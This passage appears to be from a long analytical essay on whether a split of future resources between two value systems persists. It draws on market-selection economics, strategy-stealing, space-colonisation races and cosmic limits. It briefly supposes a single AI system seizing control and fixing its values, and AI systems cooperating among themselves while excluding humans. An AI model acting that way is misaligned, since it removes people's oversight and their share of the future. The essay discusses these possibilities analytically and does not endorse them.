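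Whether the best forecasters become the richest depends on how people invest. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, recalls the result that, among investors who all save by the same rule, those who follow the Kelly rule eventually own everything. If nobody follows it, the best forecasters may not become the richest, because even a good forecaster can bet too much. In Sandroni's own model, investors have the same discount factor and can trade a complete set of claims. Accurate forecasters then keep their consumption, while the share of anyone who makes repeated errors vanishes.

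Blume and Easley (2006) proved a more general version in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* In any Pareto-optimal allocation in their model, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Learning from experience helps but may not be enough, because among people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth, those who consider a smaller range of possibilities have an advantage.

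For example, suppose Alice is certain that a coin is fair, and she is right. Bob starts with no idea of its bias, treats every bias as equally likely, and learns from each toss. If half the tosses land heads, Alice's priority is about 8 times Bob's after 100 tosses, 80 times after 10,000 and 800 times after a million. Bob's forecasts become almost perfect, but his early errors and the small later ones add up without limit. His share falls to 1% after about 15,000 tosses. If he had kept insisting that heads had a 60% chance, it would have fallen that far after about 225.

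One of Blume and Easley's theorems gave a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish when traders may both learn and differ in patience (their discount factors). Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, which leaves open how far one can predict which trader will vanish in such cases.

Where each investor's error stays constant, a single number decides the matter. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, showed that an investor survives if and only if they have the lowest *survival index*. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, derives the index for a broader model. Without learning or habits, the formula reduces to

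κ = ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + ½((m − μ)/σ)².

Here ρ is the investor's discount rate, m is the growth rate the investor expects, and γ measures risk aversion. The economy's true average growth rate is μ, and its volatility is σ.

Suppose volatility is 15% a year and B overestimates growth by one percentage point. The last term then adds 0.22 percentage points to B's index. If A forecasts correctly, and both have logarithmic utility and the same patience, an equal split becomes 99:1 in A's favor after about 2,100 years. Yan calls the process "excessively slow", which is fair for financial markets, but 2,100 years is a short time for a division meant to last millions of years.

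The index also shows that differences in discount rates or risk aversion can easily outweigh accuracy. If B's discount rate were 0.3 points lower than A's, B would end up with nearly everything despite its forecasting error. Risk aversion matters when the economy grows. With average growth of 2%, raising γ from 1 to 2 adds almost 0.9 points to the index, four times as much as B's forecasting error. The same effect gave the satiable B a shrinking share of a growing stock.

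### When worse forecasters survive

QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives the classical conditions these results need: utility adds up over time and across possible outcomes, and total resources stay between fixed limits. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that market selection holds if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result cannot be extended much further.

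The hypothesis also requires complete markets. Blume and Easley found that it can fail if people cannot trade on every event. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) models households that can borrow only against collateral. In its numerical results, those with mistaken beliefs survive because they can't lose income that they are unable to pledge.

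Parties who want a lasting mixture could create such a limit on purpose. If A and B start with half each and make half of each share off limits for betting, betting can't leave either with less than a quarter of the total. But they would have to give up bets that both find attractive. In the cake example, guaranteeing each person half a cake would cut their expected utility from 27 to 20.

The best-known exception arises under *recursive preferences*, which allow risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption over time to vary separately. In the standard utility function, one number fixes both. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) studies two types of agent with recursive preferences. He finds that when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the willingness to shift consumption over time, the less accurate type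 dominates or both types survive in broad ranges of plausible parameters.

People who are wrongly convinced that their bets will pay well may save more to take advantage of the returns they expect. If their mistakes reduce the growth of their wealth by 0.2 percentage points a year but the extra saving adds 0.5, their wealth grows faster than that of accurate forecasters. Optimists' wealth may also grow faster because they hold more of the risky assets that earn higher returns on average.

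Critch's theorem also does not apply if either A or B has these preferences. It allows any utility function over histories, including one that is not additive over time, but it assumes that each party maximises expected utility, which people with recursive preferences generally don't do.

### Vanishing shares and lasting effects on prices

Even when a share goes to zero, it may take an extremely long time. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, models two investors with the same preferences in a complete market. One has correct beliefs about growth, while the other, the "dogmatist", makes errors that change over time. Majumdar calls the sum of the squares of these errors *total disagreement*. The dogmatist's share of consumption goes to zero if and only if total disagreement grows without limit. Otherwise, both investors keep a positive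 share for ever.

In Majumdar's main numerical case, the dogmatist starts with 5% of consumption and initially underestimates growth by about 3.4 percentage points. Volatility is 15% and utility is logarithmic. The outcome depends on how fast the error fades.

| How the error changes | When the dogmatist's median share falls below 1% |
|---|---|
| Stays at 3.4 points | After about 65 years |
| Fades in proportion to 1/√(1 + years), as in Majumdar's case | After more than 10²⁸ years |
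| Halves every ten years | Never; it settles at about 4.2% |

In Majumdar's case the share goes to zero in the limit, but its median is still about 3.6% after a million years. Proving that a party's share eventually goes to zero is therefore not enough to predict how much the party will hold over any timescale the parties care about.

Meanwhile, the dogmatist's beliefs matter more for the price of a payment the more distant it is. Majumdar considers a bond that pays one unit of consumption at a fixed future date. The weight of the dogmatist's beliefs in its price is 5.8% for a payment in 10 years and 6.7% for one in 30 years, and it approaches 100% as the date moves further away. The dogmatist is a pessimist who has bet on the economy doing badly. Bad outcomes are rare, but when one occurs, the dogmatist is relatively rich and an extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal. Because the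 bond pays the same amount whatever happens, these outcomes account for much of its value.

Majumdar's *net disagreement* adds up the errors with their signs, so optimism at one time can offset pessimism at another. If the dogmatist swings regularly between the two, total disagreement still grows and the dogmatist's share still vanishes, but the weight of the dogmatist's beliefs in bond prices never settles.

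*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) had already shown that survival and influence on prices are separate matters. For a split between value systems, though, influence on prices is a poor substitute for a share of the resources. The pessimist's forecast can affect what others pay to move resources into the distant future, and so how much they save, but it doesn't make them spend those resources on the pessimist's aims. The effect is also small over ordinary horizons, raising the price of the 30-year bond by only 1.8%. The pessimist does keep a large claim in the rare futures where growth turns out very badly, so substantial resources could still go to the pessimist's aims in those futures.

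### Whether the loser would honour the contract

Critch's theorem describes the best policy for a machine that the parties build and then leave alone. A follow-up, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), extends the argument to contracts and treaties. It argues that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided that the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. It leaves for future work the case in which the owners keep some control over the system.

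When the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing. If he can still switch the robot off or take a slice, he has a strong reason to do so. An impatient party whose share declines as planned has already received the early consumption it wanted in exchange, whereas Bob gave up half a cake for a bet he lost. Later holders of his values may feel even less bound by a forecast they never made.

If Alice expects Bob to back out whenever he loses, she won't agree to pay when she loses. The bets then have to stay small enough that the loser would rather pay than back out. Suppose either party could secure a quarter of the resources by breaking the agreement, and both have logarithmic utility. From an equal start, the shares could move no further than 75:25. Alice would reach that limit at the third of her ten successful predictions, and the other seven would gain her nothing. Weak enforcement would thus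 preserve the mixture, but it would also prevent bets that both parties wanted. With strong enforcement, which later parts of the agreement might provide, Bob could lose almost everything.

### What better advice would change

Both papers assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Most real disagreements begin with one side knowing something the other doesn't. Critch points out that if Bob has observed things Alice hasn't, she should treat his beliefs as evidence. She might even give him more priority in the machine in return for what he knows, which would change the shares before any bet had been settled.

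Superintelligent advisers could make such exchanges much easier. If they gave both parties the same evidence and the parties trusted them, many disagreements about facts would disappear before anyone signed, along with the bets based on those disagreements. By Majumdar's result, some disagreement could remain, but the advice would have to shrink the remaining errors fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum.

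The parties do not all have to become independent experts either. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the market models to agents whose beliefs depend partly on the market's consensus. It also points out that when two people have opposite biases, the average of their forecasts may be more accurate than either one, and a market that eliminates one of them loses this benefit. Parties who moved towards a common forecast would have less to bet on and could keep the benefit of both views.

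Small differences in belief would still matter if a machine made a great many observations. Suppose Alice correctly gives a certain kind of event a 50% chance and Bob insists on 50.1%. With one observation a second, the expected shift would turn an equal split into 99:1 in about 27 days. Bob could avoid most of this loss by learning from the results, so the danger is greatest for a party that refuses to revise its beliefs. A party might refuse deliberately if it regarded a factual belief as part of its identity or distrusted the advisers.

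If Alice and Bob sign an agreement before they consult a superintelligence, they can bet on what it will tell them. Alice might be 90% sure that it will confirm her view of some scientific question, while Bob is 90% sure that it will confirm his. Their agreement would then move a large share to one of them when the answer arrived. They could even bet on whether the superintelligence would endorse their moral views. A disagreement about values alone gives them nothing to bet on, because it involves no prediction about what anyone will observe, but they can bet if they also disagree about what the superintelligence will say.

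## Whether some values grow faster than others

Thrift, luck and accurate forecasts can all increase a party's share, but none of them depends directly on what the party ultimately wants. Its ultimate aims might also affect how fast it grows. Suppose A wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives, while B wants only to expand. If B's aim lets it grow even slightly faster, B's share will increase over time, even if A saves and invests just as well.

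### Expanding first and choosing later

The main reason to think that final aims make no difference to growth is *strategy-stealing*, where supporters of one value system copy whatever method of gaining resources works best for supporters of another, and still use the resources for their own ends. The name comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy. *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to humans competing with AI systems that don't share their values. If the humans can gain influence by the same methods as the AI systems, they can decide later what to do with it.

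This works only if A has a reason to expand, which it does because flourishing lives take matter and energy. Most other aims provide the same reason, but someone who thinks it wrong to disturb lifeless worlds would not copy B.

A also has to be willing to wait. If it spends its resources on good lives now, B outgrows it, just as Becker's patient household outgrew the impatient one. This kind of competition favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who cares about happy strangers in a million years has as much reason to save as someone who wants a universe full of their own descendants, and much more reason than someone who mainly wants comfort for people alive today. For many people the argument already fails at this step, because they value the near future itself.

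Carrying A's aims along must slow A's expansion very little. Suppose both parties send out probes that travel to a new star, build copies of themselves and send those on. Each probe needs an enormous store of star maps and technical knowledge. Instructions for what to build at the end might add a billionth to that store, which is itself only a small part of the probe's mass. If the extra load slowed A's probes by a trillionth, they would be less than four days behind B's after ten billion years.

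A's aims then have to survive until A acts on them, and A must eventually be able to stop copying B. If it matched B forever, it would never have resources to spare for flourishing lives. The plan makes sense if unclaimed territory eventually runs out and A can hold its share without continuing to race.

Most objections to strategy-stealing are that one value system might be unable or unwilling to do what another does. Evolution also seems to count against it, since it has mostly produced animals that look after themselves and their kin. But animals don't plan over centuries, so selection could work only on drives such as hunger and fear. Human parents can't copy their values exactly into their children either, and a foundation's new staff bring their own values. AI systems that plan far ahead and pass on their aims exactly would face neither limit, though whether anyone can build them is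 an open question.

### Why a minority has no guarantee

Jessica Taylor's post *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the mathematics behind the argument. In a symmetric *unit-sum* game, every player has the same options, and the players' shares always add up to one. Suppose 99 of 100 players hold A's values and one holds B's. Each of the 99 can choose its moves the same way B's player does. Every player then expects a hundredth of the total, so A's side expects 99 hundredths.

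The reasoning works for majorities, but a minority cannot rely on it. Suppose 101 players each pick one of 100 numbers, and those who picked the most popular number divide the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a randomly chosen number, the other 50 can't copy that choice because they don't know it, so they can expect at most 1% of the prize between them.

A party with a third of the resources is at a disadvantage whenever success depends on coordinating in secret with a majority. Competition for distant stars may be different, because each star is a separate prize and a small party can reach some of them first. A minority that relies on strategy-stealing, which means copying the majority's strategy to keep its own share, assumes that the real contest will resemble the competition for stars.

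### Races that an agreement can stop

The theorem also assumes that the total is fixed, and in a race it usually isn't. Suppose A and B each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each can burn part of what it has to go faster, and each gets a share of the second galaxy proportional to what it burned. If both want resources for later use, each will burn half of its holding and finish with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy evenly instead of racing, each would have a whole one.

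The race wastes a quarter of all resources but leaves the two parties with equal shares. Arms races can do the same. Since both parties lose, both have a reason to sign an agreement that prevents the race, if they can trust each other to keep it.

Now suppose B cares only about how much of the second galaxy it claims and has no use for what it leaves behind, so it burns everything. A's best response is to burn about a fifth of a galaxy, which leaves A with 0.59 of a galaxy in total and B with 0.71. B's share of what remains has risen from 50% to 55%. A could have kept the shares equal by burning everything too, but it would then have had only half a galaxy instead of 0.59.

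Even this B might accept a deal. If A offers it three quarters of the second galaxy on condition that neither burns anything, B gets more territory than it would have won, and A ends up with 0.75 galaxies instead of 0.59. But B now owns 62.5% of the total, because its willingness to burn everything improved its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal). If B really has no use for its half of the first galaxy, A might be able to trade for that too.

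No such deal is possible with holders that value consuming resources or spreading fast for its own sake, because slowing down would deny them what they want. Some writers call these values *locust-like*. Their holders might also enjoy building weapons, in which case a treaty could not end an arms race with them. The remedy would be to stop anyone from creating such holders or letting them grow, which would require enforcement.

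A party can also lose because it cares about what happens if its rival wins. Suppose only one of A and B can win, and each in turn may take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and ruin at 0.

A moves first. If both decline to gamble, each has an even chance of winning, so B would rather gamble. A therefore expects 1.2 if it declines, 1.8 if it gambles and 2 if it surrenders, so it surrenders. B gets everything, though nobody takes any risk and no resources are wasted. Both have the same gamble available, but B can use it as a threat because A prefers defeat to a serious risk of ruin.

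### Methods that only some holders will use

The best-known worry is that moral constraints slow a value system's growth. If B lies and steals whenever doing so benefits it, and A never does, then A forgoes some gains, though it may make others because parties prefer to deal with someone they can trust. Free and open societies have done well against dictatorships, which is encouraging, but that evidence covers about a century and a small number of countries, and quite different arrangements may do better with future technology.

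A may also have people to protect. Biological humans are unlikely to remain competitive workers once machines can do every job, but human values could still compete if AI systems worked on humans' behalf while humans decided what the work was for. Parents who hire a security guard for their children do not need the children to be good at fighting. The humans would still be fragile, and a rival could threaten them. If A needed these people alive to work out what they wanted, it could not store its aims in a file and rebuild the people later.

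Simple aims also have an advantage because success is easier to check, which makes it easier to train an AI system or run an institution to pursue them. A company can count clicks more easily than it can measure whether its users' lives are going well. A group may also find it easier to unite around a simple aim, and some values may be easier to persuade people of, whether or not they are better.

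Pausing to reflect can also shrink a value system's share. If A stops growing for ten years while it decides whether its methods are acceptable, and B grows at 5% a year, an equal split becomes 38 to 62. This is a serious loss, but if both then grow at the same rate, A's share stays at 38%.

These disadvantages do not always fall on the better party, since B may have its own scruples or people to protect. It is a little too easy to show that strategy-stealing fails against some conceivable rival, because one can always describe a holder whose final aim is to do whatever wins. A needs to know which rivals will actually exist and how much they will own, which nobody knows yet.

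### The cost of keeping values the same

People disagree more broadly about whether competition will continue to shape values once AI systems run the economy. It would stop doing so if a single AI system improved itself, took control and fixed its values permanently. It would also stop if many AI systems competed but each designed successors that shared its values exactly, because the initial mixture of values would then persist. But if AI systems cannot guarantee what their successors will want, competition may continue to favour some values over others.

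Suppose a new design would double a holder's growth rate, but nobody can yet show that it would preserve the holder's aims. A holder that wants its successors to share its aims will test the design for years or reject it, while one that is happy for any successor to flourish, whatever it wants, can adopt the design immediately. The second holder can also send out copies it cannot supervise. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies became very influential and carried much of the parent country's culture with them.

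A holder that is careless about passing on its values may have many successors but fail to spread those values, because the successors want something completely different. So competition would probably favour an intermediate level of care, enough for successors to resemble their makers but not enough to stop values from changing.

Computers solve part of A's problem. A can store several copies of its aims, compare them and correct any errors, so random mutation should be far rarer than in living things. But this protects only the text of the instructions, and doesn't ensure that a new kind of mind will interpret them as the old one did. Today's AI systems also have no separate component containing their goals that engineers could move unchanged into a better system.

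The delay from checking may also be temporary. Once technology stops improving, A has no new designs to check and can use the last one it trusted. A's loss therefore depends on how many important redesigns lie ahead and how long each takes to verify. No one has a good estimate of either.

### Selection within and between civilisations

If final aims do affect growth, selection can operate among the members of a civilisation and between civilisations that meet in space. Supporters of the *grabby values selection thesis* argue that both processes favour values that encourage expansion. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1998 that once a wave of colonisation had travelled far from its origin, the colonists at its leading edge would mainly value whatever kept them there.

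Selection between values is probably stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, because many groups within it can compete over many generations. But if a civilisation fixes its values early, only competition with other civilisations remains, and there may be few within reach.

The groups keenest to expand will, almost by definition, expand the most, but it is hard to say how much more than others. Groups with other aims would also have a reason to colonise early, because otherwise rivals would leave no room for them. They could take territory first and pursue their aims afterwards. Two groups that would build completely different societies might therefore spread at almost the same speed.

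This reply works less well for people who want to avoid causing suffering. A can wait until the race is over to build a good society, but by then it will be too late to prevent harm caused by the race itself. For example, the machines that do the work might suffer, or expansion might lead to war with other civilisations.

Suppose fast expansion produces ten units of happiness and three of suffering per galaxy, while a slower method produces the same happiness and no suffering. B counts only happiness, so it always expands fast. A subtracts suffering from happiness, so each galaxy is worth 7 to it if settled fast and 10 if settled slowly. A will choose the slow method if it would lose less than 30% of the galaxies it could get by expanding fast. If it would lose more, A will expand fast too. A holder that weighs suffering against growth in this way limits how far it falls behind, but one that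 absolutely refuses to cause suffering has no such limit.

Cautious people might instead join the fast expanders and press for more care from within. But a project trying to win a race will tend to push out those who slow it down, so the ones who remain are likely to be those who complain least.

### When competition rewards cooperation

Competition need not eliminate all but the value systems that expand fastest. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge considers a future in which many AI systems compete and none takes control. His first example is plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it cannot be best at everything, and every successful species creates opportunities for others that can live off it.

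Millidge gives particular weight to *frequency-dependent selection*. When one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Similarly, weaker states can ally against the strongest.

A split could last if a value system grew faster relative to its rival as its share of resources shrank. Suppose value system A grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than value system B when each has half the resources, but A's growth rate relative to B's rises by 0.1 points for every ten percentage points by which A's share falls below half. The two effects cancel when A has 40%, so its share settles there. If A's disadvantage at an equal split were more than half a point, its rarity could not make up for it, and A would still disappear.

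Lasting diversity doesn't guarantee that any particular party survives. Plankton in the ocean have remained diverse, but over hundreds of millions of years many species have died out and new ones have replaced them. Similarly, the future could remain a mixture of value systems even if A and B both disappeared.

Millidge goes further and argues that competition can produce values we would recognise. Affection helps animals form alliances, curiosity helps them learn, and anger helps them punish cheats. On this view, human kindness is partly a product of fierce competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. But he thinks this happens only under certain conditions:

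- the parties have roughly equal power, so that several of them together can restrain any one;
- they can gain from dealing with each other;
- cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it;
- they meet repeatedly and remember who cheated;
- they can communicate well;
- they can't calculate the consequences of every act, and so rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

AI systems might not meet these conditions. One could become much more powerful than the rest. Two systems that each had a single aim, such as making paperclips or making staples, would have little to trade. If AI systems could read each other's minds, they might cooperate far better than humans do, but they would have no need for trust. With enough computing power, they could work out exactly when breaking a promise would benefit them, instead of following a rule against it.

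Holders of different values might also merge. A commenter on Millidge's talk describes a holder with 1% of the bargaining power joining a much larger mind, which then gives 1% weight to the smaller one's aims. This leaves one owner with a mixture of aims, which resembles the jointly owned machine in Critch's paper.

Other commenters object that cooperation differs from friendship. Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will abandon a partner who is no longer useful. AI systems could also cooperate with each other and exclude people. One commenter notes that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Millidge largely accepts this. He replies that competition can produce good values, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

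His best evidence is that creatures with human values evolved under competition, which refutes the idea that competition always removes everything except the drive to expand. But this is only one case, and humans have often treated weaker animals badly. The talk gives A some reason to hope that its rivals will be tolerable, but little reason to expect its own share to last.

### What a 1% cost would do

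Suppose these effects together make A grow 1% more slowly than B. If B grows at 5% a year, A grows at 4.95%. By the earlier formula for the odds, an equal split becomes 99:1 in B's favor after about 9,200 years.

But B's resources would have to multiply by about 10²⁰⁰ along the way, which is impossible because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If B's resources grow by a factor of G, A's grow by a factor of G^0.99, so the ratio of B's resources to A's grows by a factor of G^0.01. The final shares therefore depend on the total amount of growth, not its speed.

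| Total growth of B's resources | A's share if it grows 0.1% more slowly | 1% more slowly | 10% more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 49.8% | 48% | 33% |
| 10¹⁰ times | 49.4% | 44% | 9% |
| 10³⁴ times | 48% | 31% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁰⁰ times | 39% | 1% | Practically zero |

Humanity's energy use today would have to grow by very roughly a factor of 10³⁴ to match the output of 20 billion galaxies like ours. Over that much growth, a 1% lower growth rate would reduce A's share from half of the total to a little under a third. That is a large loss, but the future would still be a mixture. A 10% lower growth rate would leave A with almost nothing.

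But the shares could keep changing after growth stopped if holders could take resources from one another. In a flask already full of microbes, a type that leaves 1% more descendants per generation goes from half of the population to 99% in about 460 generations, even though the total does not rise. A 1% disadvantage that A could survive during expansion would then eventually eliminate it.

Nobody can yet measure how much of a disadvantage A's values would be in growth. That depends on how hard it is to verify a successor's values, whether the fastest ways to expand do harm that A cares about, and whether anyone with locust-like values ever gains enough resources to compete. How long the disadvantage would compound depends on how far physics allows B to expand and whether B can take A's existing resources by force.

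## How the limits of space and energy slow or stop the drift

Figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) imply that, if humanity's power use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 3,900 years to match the combined output of all the galaxies we could ever affect. But nothing travels faster than light, and light crosses only a small part of the Milky Way in that time. Growth would therefore have to slow long before then, and any drift that depends on growth would slow with it.

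### From compound growth to cubic growth

A value holder that expands from one planet at a steady speed controls a growing sphere. The sphere's volume increases with the cube of time, so a holder that has expanded for twice as long has eight times as much space. Even at the speed of light, after 150 years the volume grows by only 2% a year. After 3,000 years it grows by 0.1% a year, and after three million years by 0.0001%.

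A holder can also get more out of the territory it already has. If it collected all the Sun's light instead of only the part that reaches Earth, it would have about two billion times as much power. But it can make that gain only once per star.

The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching faster and faster, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and roughly three of them pass out of reach each year. After about 150 billion years, our descendants will be unable to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

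How much of this a holder can reach depends heavily on how fast its ships travel. Ships that maintain a tenth of the speed of light can go a tenth as far as light, so they can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to settle everything within reach. Each probe carries a self-copying machine, which might weigh as little as 30 grams, to another galaxy, where it builds more probes. The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury. They estimate that automated equipment could take the planet apart in about 31 years. Launching probes at every reachable galaxy would then take at most six hours of the Sun's output. If each machine weighed 500 tons, it could take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

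| Launch speed | Greatest distance | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion |

These totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. Their probes also coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows them.

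Under compound growth, a lasting gap in growth rates keeps increasing the ratio between two holders' resources, but under cubic growth, a lasting gap in speed keeps that ratio fixed. Suppose A and B each expand into their own half of the sky, and B's ships are 1% faster. B's territory is then 1.01³, or about 1.03, times as large as A's after both a thousand years and a million, so A's share of the total stays at 49.3%.

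### First arrival or assigned sectors

A keeps 49.3% only because it has half of the sky to itself. If both parties start from the solar system and aim for the same stars, with each star going to whoever arrives first, B gets every star.

| B's advantage in speed | A's share if first arrival decides | A's share if each has half the sky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Practically nothing | 49.9% |
| 1% | Practically nothing | 49.3% |
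| 10% | Practically nothing | 43% |
| 100% | Practically nothing | 11% |

Even an advantage far too small to appear in the table would be enough. Over a billion light years, a ship one part in a billion faster arrives about a year earlier.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that a difference in wealth has the same effect. The richer of two groups can send a probe as heavy as its rival's to every place the rival is aiming for, and use its extra resources to make its probes faster. If first arrival decides ownership, a 51 to 49 split at launch could end with the richer group owning every place its rival was aiming for.

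The poorer group has some ways to resist. It could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, although a rival that learned of the plan could do the same. It could also settle nearby stars first and use their energy for a faster launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it settles nearby stars first. To beat its rival, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources before the final launch. But the richer group loses only because it failed to claim the nearby stars itself.

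Physics also limits how fast a group's probes can travel, however wealthy the group is. At very high speeds, a grain of dust can destroy a probe, and thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. Once both groups travel at the highest speed their probes can survive, extra wealth no longer guarantees an earlier arrival. They might then gamble on sending large numbers of probes that will each probably fail.

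Assigned sectors greatly reduce the loss from waiting. By Ord's figures, A would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies in its sector if it waited a million years, and 1% if it waited about 50 million. A could use this time to reflect on its values, or to check that a new probe design preserved them. If galaxies instead went to whoever arrived first, and A left a million years after B at the same speed, A would find an owner everywhere it went.

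Sectors also give the parties something to trade. If B's ships are 10% faster than A's, about a quarter of what B could reach in A's half of the sky is too far away for A to reach. A could sell B the right to settle there, and both would gain.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers three ways to allocate star systems. Giving them to whoever arrives first favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and auctioning them favours whoever is richest. Allocating them according to a principle need not favour either, but the principle might be wrong.

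The date of an auction matters because unequal saving changes the parties' relative wealth before the auction. If A and B have equal wealth when they sign, an auction that day would let each buy half of the stars. If B's wealth then grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than A's, an auction 700 years later would let B buy about two thirds of them.

### Hanson's race at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models space colonization over many generations. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and send "seeds" to other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first owns them. The colonists have different values and are free to act on them, so after enough generations the colonists at the frontier are those who travel at the highest average speed anyone can sustain.

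At this front, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If two survived, a colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead of the others, and this would continue until no colony had a surplus left to give up. If an oasis had enough resources for a million seeds, its colonists would use everything on them and gain one new oasis.

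Colonists would also devote a great deal of resources to seeds that survive the journey. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

In such a race, A could not keep up with B and also save resources for flourishing lives. If it planned to expand first and choose later, it could not choose until the race ended. In Hanson's model, large amounts of unused resources remain behind the front, and a slower party might want them. But he expects the colonists who fall behind to hurry after the front instead of staying to use what it left behind.

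Sandberg doubts the waste would be so great. Hanson's colonists make many short journeys, which gives selection many generations to act. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three rounds of launches are enough to reach every star. The energy needed even for very fast probes is also tiny compared with what they could claim. Sandberg still thinks large waste is possible if parties who have reached the speed limit keep spending resources on more chances to arrive first.

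An agreement to divide space would remove the reason to race, but someone would have to keep trespassers out. In an email discussion of the model in March 1998, Hanson pointed out that effective property rights would slow the colonists down, so anyone who broke the rules could get ahead of them. The resources needed to catch a rule-breaker would grow roughly exponentially with the length of their lead, so the guards would have to travel with the front from the start. Hanson (2008) argued that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

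That era must end because the settlers eventually lose touch with one another. A ship that goes more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can never come back, and no message it sends from there can reach home. About seven eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond halfway. Sandberg warns that the parties may waste a great deal if they have not set good rules before they lose contact.

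### Whether an owner could keep a star system

Forethought argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer (defence dominance), the first allocation of them could last indefinitely. Even a weak owner could then keep its systems, and conquest would no longer redraw borders as it often has on Earth.

Defence is probably easy, because an attacker has to send its forces across light years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender has the energy of a whole star. An attacker that wants only resources gains nothing if the attack uses up more than the system would yield. A small owner could therefore be safe beside a very large neighbour.

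Sandberg adds that an owner able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have used up some of its own resources on the attack and gained nothing. This threat deters only invaders who want the resources, not those who want the owner gone. It is also less believable if the owner's people live in the system, because they would lose their home or their lives.

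Castles and trenches each favoured the defender until attackers found ways to overcome them, so an advantage in defending star systems might not last either. Star systems would stay secure only if defence remained easier than attack, both while technology was improving and after it stopped. Forethought considers this plausible, but nobody knows what the best weapons will be. The structures that collect a star's light most efficiently might be easy targets, because they could not move out of the way quickly. An attacker might also find a way to set off a destructive chain reaction. If owners had to give up their most productive structures to stay safe, they would have less energy even if every attack failed.

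Defence dominance can also work against the agreement, because it protects whoever holds a territory, even if the agreement gave it to someone else. Suppose B's faster ships settle in A's half of the sky before A arrives. If B can defend those systems with few resources, A cannot remove it. The agreed split is therefore safe only if each party reaches its own territory first, or if something such as AI-enforced property rights keeps the other out.

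It also doesn't stop drift that the owners agree to. An impatient owner can still sell its star systems to a patient one, and any owner can still lose star systems in a bet. Forethought accepts that trade and gifts could change who owns what, but expects the final allocation to depend very strongly on the initial one.

Cosmic expansion will eventually end attacks and sales between groups of galaxies. In about 150 billion years, neither ships nor messages will be able to pass from one group to another. The parties could make their split more durable by dividing the universe into whole groups instead of dividing each galaxy, because rivals that share a galaxy will still be neighbours after the groups lose contact.

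### When the stock can only shrink

After the parties have claimed everything within reach, they can only use up what they have. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) concludes that every civilisation must eventually end in a universe like ours, whose expansion keeps accelerating.

Suppose A and B each own half of a fixed stock of energy. In every era, A uses 1% of what it has left and B uses 10% of what it has left. They never trade or fight.

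| Eras passed | A's share of what remains | Part of the original stock A has used | Part of the original stock B has used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 5% | 33% |
| 20 | 87% | 9% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% | 49.7% |
| 500 | Practically all | 49.7% | 50% |

After 50 eras, A owns about 99% of what is left, but it has taken nothing from B and has so far used much less than B. In the long run, each uses half of the original stock. A very unequal division late on therefore does not by itself show that anyone broke the agreement.

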